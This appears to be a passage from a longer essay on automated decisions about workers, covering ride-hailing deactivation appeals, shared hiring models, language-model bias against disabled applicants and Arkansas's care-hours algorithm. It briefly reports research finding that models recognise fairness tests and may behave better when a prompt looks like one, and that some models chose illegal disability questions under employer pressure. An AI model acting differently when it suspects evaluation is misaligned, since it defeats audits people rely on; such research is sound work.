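In 2021 Seattle became the first American city to let ride-hailing drivers challenge "deactivation", the platforms' term for removal, before an independent arbitrator. Schwartz, Weber and Brown (2023), in *Deactivation with and without Representation*, evaluated the system using 1,420 cases from July 2021 to January 2023. They also surveyed 134 drivers and held focus groups with 16. A centre run by the Drivers Union helped drivers with their cases.

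*UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023) reports that about 80% of the drivers the union helped got their accounts back. Over half of the removals were for minor problems, such as an expired licence, a scanned copy in place of an original document, or a false finding in an automated background check. Another 44% concerned safety, including passengers' complaints. Drivers who succeeded were without access for a median of 111 days. In the survey, 87% of drivers relied on the income for basic needs, so even a successful appeal could come too late to prevent serious harm.

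The 80% does not mean that the companies were wrong in that share of all removals, because drivers with strong cases are more likely to seek help, and some probably regained access by renewing a document. Lyft called the method flawed because it left out the other ways drivers could ask for a review. Uber said that humans control its decisions. The union helped recruit drivers for the survey and focus groups but did not pay for the study.

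Uber and Lyft removed white drivers and drivers of colour at similar rates, but drivers of colour were more likely to get their accounts back. Schwartz and colleagues conclude that the companies removed drivers of colour more often for problems that were easy to resolve. This could reflect bias by passengers or staff. According to The Stand's *UW study* (2023), 83% of the drivers surveyed did not speak English as a first language, so the difference could also reflect paperwork rules that the companies applied equally to everyone. A rule that demands perfect documents may also catch more dyslexic drivers, but the study compared drivers by race and does not show whether it does.

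In Chicago, fewer than 4% of over 30,000 removed drivers regained access, Walk-Morris reports. That figure includes drivers who never appealed, so it is not comparable with Seattle's 80%. Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* describes a New York survey in which 95% of the drivers who had appealed said they were still locked out. The Independent Drivers Guild, which represents New York drivers, disputed the survey and said it had won back over 4,000 accounts in a year, or 90% of the cases it opened. Uber could not confirm the number, according to Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers*.

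The guild also said that drivers can often return once they fix a late inspection or a missing document, but that false accusations by passengers are harder to overturn without evidence such as video from the car. Low ratings are harder still, because appeals work best against errors of fact. If one passenger in ten takes off a star because the analyst is quiet, none of his 500 ratings contains a false statement he could disprove, and a reviewer would find that the average was calculated correctly.

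*Fired by an App* (2023), a survey of California drivers, found that many had trouble finding out why a company had removed them. The Asian Law Caucus reports that 30% of removed drivers got no explanation, and that 45% believed customers' discrimination was behind it. Those beliefs are weak evidence of how often discrimination was the cause, but drivers who get no explanation have little to appeal against.

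### The newer rules

Washington State has since replaced Seattle's system for ride-hailing drivers with a statewide one. Under a 2023 agreement, Uber drivers who lose access for three days or more can appeal, and if the two sides cannot settle within 30 days, the company must show just cause. *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement*, from the state's Department of Labor and Industries, lists what drivers cannot appeal, including removals for fraud, harassment and assault. These exceptions protect passengers from dangerous drivers, but they could also shut out a driver whom an identity check wrongly labelled a fraud, or an autistic driver whose manner a passenger reported as harassment.

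Since January 2025, a separate Seattle law has covered other app-based workers, including those on Uber Eats and Instacart but not Uber rides, according to The Race to the Bottom's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Seattle’s App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*. Companies must usually give 14 days' notice of a deactivation and show workers the records behind it. Until the end of May 2027, the city may check only whether a company followed the procedure, not whether its reason was good enough, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*. Workers who dispute the reason must first challenge it with the company and then sue.

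In March 2026, a federal appeals court refused to block Seattle's App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance. By then, 249 workers had asked the city about the law. City staff had helped over 30 of them get back on the apps and had made companies repeat the deactivation process in over 20 cases, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026).

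A federal judge blocked New York's law on removing ride-hailing drivers, and unions have asked an appeals court to revive it, according to Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*. A similar law for delivery workers should take effect in January 2027. It requires 120 days' notice, a stated reason, milder penalties before removal and an independent appeal. On October 28, Uber, Instacart and Amazon sued to stop it.

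The companies' main practical objection, as Lebowitz reports it, is that workers could misuse explanations. Uber says that a courier who learns how it detected fraud can avoid detection next time, and Instacart says that even a few details can let a worker identify the customer who complained. Being identified is a real risk for a customer who reported a threat, but it is a weaker reason to withhold a summary of many customers' ratings, which identifies no one. The companies also say that removals are rare. In the past year, Instacart removed about 5% of its New York workers (about 600 people) and Amazon removed 2.9% (about 2,100).

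The European Union's Platform Work Directive gives workers the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest those decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Countries had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law, but only four met the deadline, as Stawiska reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026).

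## What happens when many employers use the same model

A courier who loses access to one app can often sign up with another, and an applicant whom one manager turns down can apply elsewhere. Trying again works because managers make different mistakes. One may distrust an employment gap that another barely notices. When many employers use the same model, it makes the same mistake about a person each time.

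Suppose that each of ten employers rejects 42% of its applicants and decides independently of the others. The chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.42 to the tenth power, or about 0.02%. If all ten use the same model and give it the same information, the chance is 42%.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, retell a case from a 2016 book by Cathy O'Neil, a critic of such systems. Kyle Behm applied for many jobs without success, then learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm. It had apparently detected his mental health condition and marked him down for it.

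### Four million applications to one vendor

The best evidence on how common cases like Behm's are comes from Bommasani and colleagues, who obtained the records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, made between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, whose games measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning. Its models favour applicants who play like current staff.

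The models recommended anyone who scored above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications did not meet this threshold. A position drew about 2,400 applications, so the researchers assume that employers rejected most applicants below the threshold without looking further.

The pooled impact ratio for Black applicants was an acceptable 0.90, but 25.87% of their applications went to positions where the software had an adverse impact on them. For Asian applicants the figure was 14.74%. If the models for those positions had recommended both groups at the rate of the most recommended group, they would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants. Applicants never give a name or race in the games, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before using it.

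The study establishes that the software produced large racial gaps in some jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, goes further and says the tools "increase racial bias". The study does not establish an increase, because it has no record of whom the same employers would have chosen without the software.

### Who failed everywhere

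Most people in the data (84%) applied to only one position. Of the 35,712 who applied to exactly four, 10% received no recommendations, compared with 4% (about 20 people) of the 522 who applied to exactly ten. Bommasani and colleagues compared rates like these with what independent decisions would produce. They then did the same for an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US firms that did not share a vendor.

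| Applications per person | Failed everywhere | Expected if decisions were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Pymetrics, four | 10% | about 3% |
| Pymetrics, ten | 4% | about 0.02% |
| Earlier experiment, four | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| Earlier experiment, ten | 3.2% | 6.4% |

The expected figures for pymetrics are rough, because they apply the average rejection rate of 41.8% to every position. The fictional applicants failed more often at four firms because those firms replied to only about a quarter of applications. Over the whole experiment, the fictional applicants' results were close to what independent decisions would produce, while the pymetrics results were not.

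Employers rarely shared a model. Only 42 models served more than one employer, and few applicants were assessed by the same one at two firms. The 555 models covered 1,746 positions, however, so some people may have been assessed by one model several times at a single employer. Different models also used the same data, because twelve of the games were common to every position and pymetrics reused each person's results for 330 days. If an applicant played badly because of a migraine, that result would have counted in every application to a pymetrics employer for almost eleven months. A migraine during an ordinary interview affects only one application, and such noise normally evens out over several, but reusing the results turned it into something close to a penalty on one person.

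Bommasani and colleagues think the extra repetition may be specific to centralized screening. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the earlier experiment made its fictional applicants equally appealing by design, leaving few lasting strengths or weaknesses for employers to agree about. Real applicants do have such differences, so competent managers deciding independently would often reject the same weak ones. If half of all applicants are strong and fail 20% of the time, while the other half are weak and fail 64% of the time, the average is still 42%. But about 0.6% of people would fail at ten independent employers, over 30 times the figure in the simple calculation.

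The data show that pymetrics' models agreed with one another, but not how much of that agreement was error. Finding that out would require following real people through several employers that use human recruiters and measuring how well they later did at work.

### Whether applying more widely would help

Because a model can score anyone whose results are on file, the researchers could also examine what would have happened if people had applied everywhere. They sampled 1,000 applicants and obtained scores for 939 of them from 495 models. Each of the 939 got at least 52 recommendations.

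That is much better than a single shared model would allow, but if the person accepted by 52 of the 495 models applied to ten positions that used ten of those models, chosen at random, all ten would reject them about a third of the time. People also don't apply at random. When the researchers limited each applicant to models that had also scored people with overlapping applications, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. Twenty-five applications are a lot for someone whose illness or impairment makes each one slow.

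A sample of 939 also provides little information about rare conditions, since it probably includes nobody with a condition that affects one person in 10,000.

How much other vendors' customers rely on the same model is disputed. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WFTV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). Workday replied that more than 11,500 organizations use its software but each configures it, and that the three features at issue come from two companies and were trained on different data (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). A hearing on whether applicants can sue as a class is due in March 2027 (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*,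 2026).

Different models can still agree more often than chance would predict. The pymetrics models did, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same in a simulation where 20 firms each picked a language model at random and about 20% of applicants got no interview. Neither result shows how Workday's features behave.

### Why people unlike current staff may lose

The pymetrics data do not record disability, so they cannot show whether disabled applicants were more likely than others to fail the screening at every employer they applied to. The study also did not measure how well the games predict job performance, and other researchers have questioned whether they do.

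There is still reason to expect people who differ from current staff to do badly. Suppose that 1% of each firm's staff share some trait that affects how they play the games. A sample of 50 employees, the minimum for a pymetrics model, has about a 60% chance of including none of them. If ten firms each train their own model on 50 people, about six of the models will have no example of a successful employee with the trait. People with the trait may still appear among the random players from the pymetrics database, whom the model treats as examples of people not to recommend. All ten models could therefore penalize the trait, even though the firms share no model and never coordinated. If managers at all ten firms had been turning such people away, the trait would be even rarer among staff, and the models would agree more.

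In an interview with Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. She noted that the workforces behind the models probably weren't very diverse, but said the study has no causal evidence. She gave the example of a balloon-popping game that measures appetite for risk, since someone near the poverty line may have learned to avoid risk for good reasons. Games that measure processing speed raise a similar question about disability, because a person with a hand tremor may be slow in a game but still respond quickly to customers. The study did not test this.

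### Whether a shared model does more harm than good

A shared model can harm employers as well as applicants. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that take turns hiring one person each from the same candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared ranking that is more accurate than its own.

When two firms hire in turn from the same candidates and both use a shared ranking, the second firm has to take the ranking's second choice. If it had ranked the candidates itself, it could often have taken its own first choice. Under fairly general conditions, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. So using a slightly more accurate shared ranking can make sense for each firm and still leave the two with worse hires than if both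 had used their own judgment.

According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel and Hellman argue that shutting people out of a whole sector is wrong even if they don't belong to any recognized group. This argument would cover an applicant who has an unusual manner but no diagnosis, and whom disability law may not protect.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that sharing a model doesn't reduce the number of jobs. If 90 firms have one job each and 100 people apply, ten will go without a job however the firms choose. With a shared ranking, the person ranked second loses the first job but gets the next one, so one rejection need not lead to another. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, reach the same conclusion and add a benefit for applicants. In their model, a shared ranking leads every firm to make offers to the same people, so everyone who is hired gets a job at their favourite firm.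 *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds a limit to the loss of overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

These results concern totals and averages, but the autistic analyst's problem is which ten people end up without jobs. Peng and Garg found that a shared ranking is more likely than independent ones to leave out people whom perfectly informed firms would have hired, though they say their model does not address bias against groups. If the shared ranking puts people like the analyst in the bottom ten, they will be out of work this year, and again next year unless the ranking changes. Hedden and Raghavan expect a decent algorithm to respond to new credentials and recent work. The analyst could earn another qualification, but he probably couldn't change how he plays a game.

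They have a stronger case that one ranking is easier to inspect for discrimination than 90. Bommasani and colleagues have done roughly that kind of inspection for race, but doing it for disability would require data that vendors mostly don't have.

A shared model could also leave most disabled applicants better off by making fewer mistakes. Suppose that managers wrongly reject qualified disabled applicants 60% of the time, independently of one another, and that a shared model wrongly rejects 30%. The share who fail everywhere would be:

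| Number of applications | Independent managers | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 30% |
| 3 | 22% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 30% |

The model is better for anyone who applies once or twice. For people who apply to ten employers, it raises the average number of successes from four to seven, but three in ten get none, whereas almost everyone would have got at least one from the managers.

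The managers' column relies on their mistakes being independent, but Hedden and Raghavan point out that human errors are correlated too. Managers tend to underrate people with non-native accents, for example. Suppose instead that every manager rejects the same 40% of qualified disabled applicants, perhaps because those applicants avoid eye contact, and rejects the rest a third of the time. The average rejection rate is still 60%, but 40% of applicants fail at all ten firms, compared with 30% under the shared model. Whether a shared model helps disabled people therefore depends on how often human managers already reject the same applicants, and no one seems to have measured that across employers.

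### Building second chances back in

Employers could keep the benefits of a shared model without shutting out as many people. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates. Firms did worst when they all relied on the same noisy estimate of each candidate, better when each made its own estimate, and slightly better still when they pooled their estimates into a shared average. Pooling works because it keeps information that a single estimate lacks, though Hedden and Raghavan doubt that it would always be practical.

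Some consider the loss of experimentation the strongest objection to shared models. If a few recruiters scroll past a candidate's profile, a hiring platform may treat this as a sign of low quality and stop showing it to anyone. When firms learn separately, one may still try the candidate and find the others were wrong. An exploration bonus like the one Li and colleagues tested could serve the same purpose within a shared model. But the employer that tries an unfamiliar candidate bears the risk, while every other user of the model gains from the result, so each employer would prefer to let another go first.

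Creel's preferred remedy is for each firm to add some randomness to its decisions. If ten employers that share a model each gave a human review to a random 10% of the applicants the model rejected, someone rejected at all ten would have about a 65% chance of at least one review. Each employer would have to review about 100 more applications for a typical pymetrics position. Bana similarly advises employers to let a random group of applicants past the screen and see how they do. This would show whether the people the model rejects can do the job, which the pymetrics data could not.

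## How language models judge disabled applicants

A general-purpose language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, can screen applicants without data on an employer's staff, unlike the models that pymetrics builds for each job. Even a small employer can therefore use one on the day it advertises a job. The employer writes a prompt describing the task and adds the job requirements and an applicant's résumé or interview transcript. The prompt also sets the form of the model's answer, such as a mark out of five, a yes or no, or a choice between two applicants.

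A language model learns mainly from general writing, not from one company's hiring records. Its biases therefore don't come from the employer's past managers, and every employer that uses the same model gets the same ones. How much the model can detect about a disability depends on the applicant's file. The autistic analyst might state his diagnosis on a form or list his membership of an autism society, or his file might show only a patchy work history and a blunt way of writing. Researchers have mostly tested how models respond to openly stated disabilities.

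### When the résumé states a disability

In the largest test of stated labels, Wang and colleagues measured a 6% gap for disabled candidates. They gave 29 language models the same task for 177 occupations, which together cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 fictional candidates from public data on the education, experience and skills the job calls for, and had a language model help turn these details into résumés. They made eight copies of each résumé that differed only in a short block stating the candidate's gender, race (Black or white) and whether they reported a disability.

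Each model judged 70,800 pairs of résumés and had to choose one candidate from each pair by answering "1" or "2". The candidates and their qualifications varied across pairs, so the researchers could estimate how much weight a model gave to a disability and how much to, say, a year of experience.

The 20 models that had been further trained to follow instructions chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. Given two equally qualified candidates, one of them disabled, these models would pick the disabled one about 48 times in 100. About a month and a half of extra work experience could make up for this disadvantage.

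The models varied widely around this average. All 20 favoured women, but some favoured disabled candidates while others penalized them. The penalty was about 4% in the occupations where disabled workers are rarest and about 9% where they are most common. These estimates are rough, because official figures on disabled workers exist only for broad groups of occupations.

### What instruction training changes

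Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast body of text. The result can continue a document but often fails to do what a user asks. Instruction training then teaches it, from selected examples and people's preferences, to answer requests helpfully and avoid harmful replies. Wang and colleagues compared ten models with the versions that existed before this training. Their estimates imply the following differences between otherwise identical candidates:

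| | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | chosen 2.6% more often | chosen 13.5% more often |
| Black candidates, compared with white | chosen 1.9% more often | chosen 10.1% more often |
| Disabled candidates, compared with non-disabled | chosen 3.4% less often | chosen 8.3% less often |
| Candidates with one more year of experience | chosen 10% more often | chosen 49% more often |

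On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the disability penalty grew by 152%. The ten models in this comparison penalized disabled candidates more than the full set of 20 did, so the models without a matching earlier version, which include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, probably penalized them less.

An employer would gain nothing by going back to a model without instruction training. Qualifications had almost no effect on these models' choices, and the researchers' statistical model explained practically none of them. Like a coin toss, such a model would treat disabled applicants equally but give strong applicants almost no better chance than weak ones.

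Although the penalty grew with instruction training, the last row of the table shows that it shrank relative to qualifications. Before training, a disabled candidate needed about 4.4 months of extra experience to cancel out the penalty. Afterwards 2.6 months was enough, because the weight on experience grew even more than the weight on disability. The noise shrank much more, so the models applied everything more consistently, including the penalty. After training, a disabled candidate who was exactly as good as a rival won 48% of the time, down from 49%, while one with an extra year of experience won 58% of the time, up from 51%.

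Among candidates with work experience, the 20 models chose disabled people about 7% less often than others. Among those without any, the gap was about 11%. Résumés without work experience also showed no skills, because skills were listed under each job. Women and Black candidates also lost part of their advantage when they had no experience, although the loss for Black candidates could be due to chance, and the models still favored both groups. These extra penalties appeared only after instruction training.

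This is the familiar problem of thin records, but the result does not cover someone with a five-year gap in work, because the fictional careers had no interruptions.

### Why disability fares worse than race or gender

Wang and colleagues suggest that the examples used in instruction training are responsible. They could check this only for Olmo 3, the one model family in their sample whose developers publish all the training data. They examined the 110,295 examples about safety, roughly 5% of the set. Disability appeared in 4.6% of them, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%.

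The difference was larger for examples about how people in a group are or should be treated, which were 22% rarer for disability than for gender and 33% rarer than for race. Examples that argued for the group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. On this account, the model has had less training in treating disabled people as equals.

The researchers also changed one candidate's label, for instance from non-disabled to disabled, and measured at each layer of the network how far this pushed the model towards choosing that candidate. At the final layer of the larger Olmo model, instruction training made the labels "female" and "Black" more favourable and "disabled" slightly less favourable. The shift was also least favourable for "disabled" in a smaller Olmo model and in one from the Chinese company Alibaba.

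The explanation is plausible but untested. The model's choices had already shown that instruction training changed how it handles the label. Measurements inside the network confirm the change but can't show why it happened. Nobody has retrained Olmo with more examples about disability to see whether the penalty shrinks.

Employers are mostly expected to ignore race and gender, whereas disability law also requires them to make adjustments. Wang and colleagues also suggest that a model could learn from this difference that a disabled employee costs more. If so, adding more examples of treating everyone identically might not help.

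### Are the models fairer than employers?

Human employers give disabled applicants 41% fewer positive replies. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models greatly reduce this penalty but don't remove it. They are probably right that the penalty is smaller with language models, but the percentages for employers and models measure different things.

A model in their test had to choose one of two candidates, so half of the candidates won. Real employers reply to only a few applicants, which widens the gap that a small penalty causes. Suppose an employer has 16 equally good candidates, one of them disabled, and a model compares them in pairs over four rounds until one is left. If the disabled candidate wins each comparison 48.3% of the time, they finish first 5.5% of the time, compared with 6.3% for each of the others. The disabled candidate is then 13% less likely to finish first, a gap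 half the size of the one that Ameri and colleagues found. This example is only illustrative, but it shows that the difference between 6% and 41% overstates the improvement.

The disclosures also differed. The résumés in Wang and colleagues' study reported "a disability" without naming it, and every rival's résumé stated whether that person had one. In the experiments on employers, applicants usually named a condition and their rivals didn't mention disability. An unnamed disability might worry an evaluator either more or less than a named one.

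Models may also behave better when a prompt looks like a test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) showed five recent models requests the models had received earlier and asked what each request was for. When the candidates were identical except for names that signalled race, or a trivial detail such as a hobby, the models identified a fairness test 89% of the time without any hint. When the candidates also differed in quality, the models did so only 2% of the time. Wang and colleagues' candidates differed in quality, but the block stating each person's race, gender and disability could still have revealed the purpose.

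The comparison suggests that openly reporting an unnamed disability hurts an applicant less with these models than disclosing a disability has hurt applicants with employers. But an employer that adopts a language model won't necessarily cut its own penalty from 41% to 6%, especially if the same managers still hold the final interviews.

### Declining to answer, and the reasons models give

Many American application forms ask applicants whether they have a disability and let them decline to answer. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, tested what happens when a language model sees the reply. They gave five models three profiles with the same name, gender and race, and said the candidates had similar qualifications. One candidate reported a disability, one reported having none and one declined to answer. The test covered 16 occupations,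 ranging from cashier to software developer.

All five models chose the candidate without a disability most often, so applicants who declined to say whether they had one were still at a disadvantage. Llama 3.2 and Mistral chose people who declined more often than people who reported a disability, while GPT-4o-mini did the opposite. Applicants can't know which model an employer uses, so a disabled applicant can't tell whether it is safer to disclose or decline. Employers can avoid this problem by not giving the model applicants' answers to the disability question.

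The experiment is weak evidence of the size of the penalty, because the label was the only thing the models had to go on. Chen and Xiao (2026) found in *Beyond the Name* that forcing a choice between near-identical résumés can create a gap by itself. They had nine models compare résumés that included a section hinting at ethnic background with versions that left it out. When a model had to pick one, it mostly took whichever came first, and one comparison with white Australian candidates gave a selection ratio of 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time and the gap vanished.

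Kamruzzaman and Kim showed their profiles in random order, so position alone can't explain their result. But a label that decides between equally qualified applicants may have almost no effect when their skills differ. Wang and colleagues weighed the label against qualifications, so their estimates are less open to this objection. The order of the résumés also had no measurable effect in their study.

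Kamruzzaman and Kim also asked the models to explain their choices. In one explanation, Mistral inferred that the man without a disability had built his career without needing accommodations and was probably more confident. In most of the explanations the researchers read, the models assumed that a disabled candidate would need accommodations, adapt badly or struggle with creative tasks. A model's explanation may not describe what caused its choice, but it can still affect a recruiter who reads it.

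For *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six models write 2,820 conversations between two hiring managers about candidates for jobs as teachers or software developers. Some of the candidates were blind or autistic, or had cerebral palsy. The researchers searched the conversations for eight kinds of harm, such as treating a disabled person as less capable or as having special powers. They found at least one kind in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, and widely used moderation tools flagged none of them.

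That percentage is high partly because the definitions are broad. They cover a manager wondering how parents will react to a blind teacher, but also a manager remarking that a candidate with the right tools can be as productive as anyone else. Many recruiters would see the second remark as support. Still, the conversations kept returning to the disability. Those about autistic candidates more often included claims of extraordinary ability, which can also harm an autistic analyst who is merely good at his job.

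### How bias changes from one model to the next

Audit results for one model may not hold for later ones. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models applications for real job postings and asked whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. The applications came in pairs that were identical except for the name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.1 percentage points, a little more than American employers did in a large field experiment. None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured white applicants, and most favoured Black applicants, by up to 3 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women.

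Only one of the 14 models, GPT-3.5, dates from before 2024, so the reversal depends heavily on it. The newer models are more consistent with one another, and the latest from OpenAI, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no gap by race or gender. Vohra and Ravikiran also found no racial or gender difference that remained after statistical correction in their five recent models, whether the models rated, accepted or ranked applicants. When the models ranked applicants, being listed first helped at least as much as belonging to any group.

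Neither study tested disability, and disability bias may not have followed the same path. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, instruction training increased the advantage of women and Black candidates but left disabled candidates at a larger disadvantage in each choice.

Some evidence on disability comes from a different task, choosing interview questions. In *HireWatch*, Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026) asked 18 models to choose 25 questions from a list of 200, of which US law forbids 50, including some about health and disability. With only a job description, forbidden questions made up at most 6.6% of any model's choices. The researchers then added memos from the employer, such as one saying that its insurer would not accept staff with existing medical conditions. With these memos, forbidden questions made up over 40% of the worst models' choices, compared with 25% if they had chosen at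 random.

Under this pressure, the models chose a forbidden question about disability or genetics roughly three times as often as one about race or colour. Some of the most popular questions sounded practical, such as whether the applicant needed an accommodation. Newer models did much better. With the insurance memo, forbidden questions made up 41.7% of GPT-4o-mini's choices and 0.6% of GPT-5.4's. Human resources professionals also chose more forbidden questions under pressure, but several of the models still did considerably worse than the professionals.

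Such questions undo the protection an applicant gets from leaving a disability off her résumé. She may have to reveal it or lie, and a model or manager will then judge the transcript containing her answer.

### What a stated label leaves out

Few applicants state on a résumé that they have a disability, so Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) tested more realistic signals in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*. They took the real CV of a disabled graduate student and made six variants, including ones for autism, deafness and depression. Each variant added four items related to disability: an award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and membership of a student organization. GPT-4 ranked each variant against the original CV ten times for a research job.

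The longer CV added disability-related achievements, so it should have won. Yet GPT-4 was biased against it, to a degree that varied with the disability. Extra awards unrelated to disability did not count against a candidate. A version of GPT-4 given instructions about disability justice was less biased. The study used one CV, one job and a model that is now old, so it is best read as the first sign of a problem.

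Research on race gives a reason to expect that indirect cues matter more than labels. Vohra and Ravikiran cite work by Hofmann and colleagues, who found that language models judged people more favorably when their race was stated openly than when it was conveyed indirectly. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that models in that work suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. If disability worked the same way, a model could treat the label "autistic" almost fairly and still mark down the analyst's way of writing. No one seems to have tested this.

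Removing labels from a résumé doesn't remove other cues to the applicant's background. Chen and Xiao gave their models résumés that named no ethnicity and listed only English as a language, and asked them to guess the applicant's background from descriptions of interests and community work. The models were right about 76% of the time overall, every time when the description was explicit, and 9% to 69% of the time when the hints were faint. When the models scored the same résumés for a job, however, the scores differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100 between ethnic groups. A model can therefore detect a trait without penalizing it, so an audit has to measure both detection and scoring.

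Tests from late 2026 have started to use fuller sets of cues, but for gender and race rather than disability. In November, Keita and colleagues gave five models versions of 2,484 résumés that differed in names, pronouns, memberships and descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The models estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions in every comparison. Where the researchers could detect an effect of the name and pronouns, these explained a third to three fifths of the gap. The descriptive words accounted for the rest, which a test that changed only names and pronouns would have missed.

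A résumé's wording or layout can change a model's decision even if it signals nothing about a group. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) rewrote the résumés of 102 fictional candidates without changing the facts. They made some wordier, turned bullet points into paragraphs, polished the prose as an AI would, or scrambled the layout as file conversion can. Between 29% and 46% of decisions about which of two candidates was better then changed, depending on the model.

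These were small models, and some of the changes corrected earlier mistakes. For most applicants such instability is random error, but it becomes a penalty if a group tends to write in a form that the model scores badly. A dyslexic applicant who submits her own unpolished prose might be penalized this way, but the researchers did not test dyslexic writing.

Evidence on employment gaps is thinner still. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models in 12 languages whether they agreed with statements about candidates with and without gaps. All ten supported the view that people with gaps are equally capable. But the study did not ask the models to choose between résumés, and a model that expresses this view could still choose the applicant without a gap.

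Testing a model on clean transcripts would also miss the errors that speech recognition makes with people who stammer. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) argue more generally that parts from different vendors can each pass a test and still discriminate when combined. They also note that research on AI hiring has neglected disability.

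The closest thing to a test of language models on real disabled applicants is a study of other software, an interactive hiring assessment taken by about 400,000 people. The study, cited by Glazko and colleagues, compared applicants who had used accommodations for colour blindness, dyslexia or ADHD with everyone else, and found that the developer's methods for preventing bias worked. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't cover disabled people who never asked for an accommodation, and the assessment did not involve reading a résumé or judging an interview.

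An employer could test how its own language model treats cues that may suggest a disability without stating one. It could copy past applicants' résumés, insert a two-year gap into each copy, and have the model score each original and its copy separately, so that neither forced choices nor list order could distort the result. Repeating the test with uncorrected spelling, or with transcripts of people who stammer, would show whether the model treats those cues differently from a stated disability. To tell whether any difference was an unfair penalty, the employer would also need to know how well such applicants do the job.

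## Exceptions, human review and the law when AI makes high-stakes decisions

Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled and elderly people wash, dress and eat at home, so they don't have to move into a nursing home. The programme, ARChoices, is part of Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Until 2016, a state nurse assessed each person at least once a year and used professional discretion to set their hours of care. The state then began using an algorithm to set the hours instead. Unlike most of the evidence on automated decisions, this case directly concerns disabled people.

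### What the Arkansas algorithm counted

Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair. A nurse had allotted her 56 hours of care a week, the maximum. When she was reassessed in 2016, her condition had not improved, but a computer program allotted her 32 hours.

A nurse still visited, but now filled in a form. It had 286 questions, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, and about 60 of the answers affected the result. The algorithm used those answers to sort people into levels of need, much as a flowchart would, and the state gave each level a standard number of hours of care. For some people, scoring three instead of four on a single question meant dozens fewer hours a month.

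Almost half of the people in the programme lost services after the switch from nurses' decisions to an algorithm, according to a federal appeals court ruling, *Elder v. Gillespie* (8th Cir. 2022). In an earlier case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (summarized by Justia), the plaintiffs said the change cut their hours by 43% on average. The state replied that nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism, that the algorithm was more objective, and that many people's hours had risen. People who lost hours answered that the state had no evidence of favouritism and no figures on how many had gained.

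Some of the cuts in care hours were mistakes. The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020) reports that the software vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced hours for hundreds of people. Brant Fries, who developed the algorithm, later estimated that leaving out diabetes had hurt about 19% of beneficiaries, though he considered the version without it defensible. Nobody in the state government had noticed the problem until Fries worked through one woman's form by hand while testifying in court.

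Software that omits diabetes allocates too little care to people with diabetes across the state and repeats the error every year, whereas a nurse who forgot about it would have affected only her own patients. The algorithm also didn't remove all the noise. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who represented the plaintiffs, found that the same people got very different scores at different assessments although their condition had not changed. Fries said that studies suggest this is rare. De Liban also found a form on which the assessor had recorded no foot problems because the person was an amputee.

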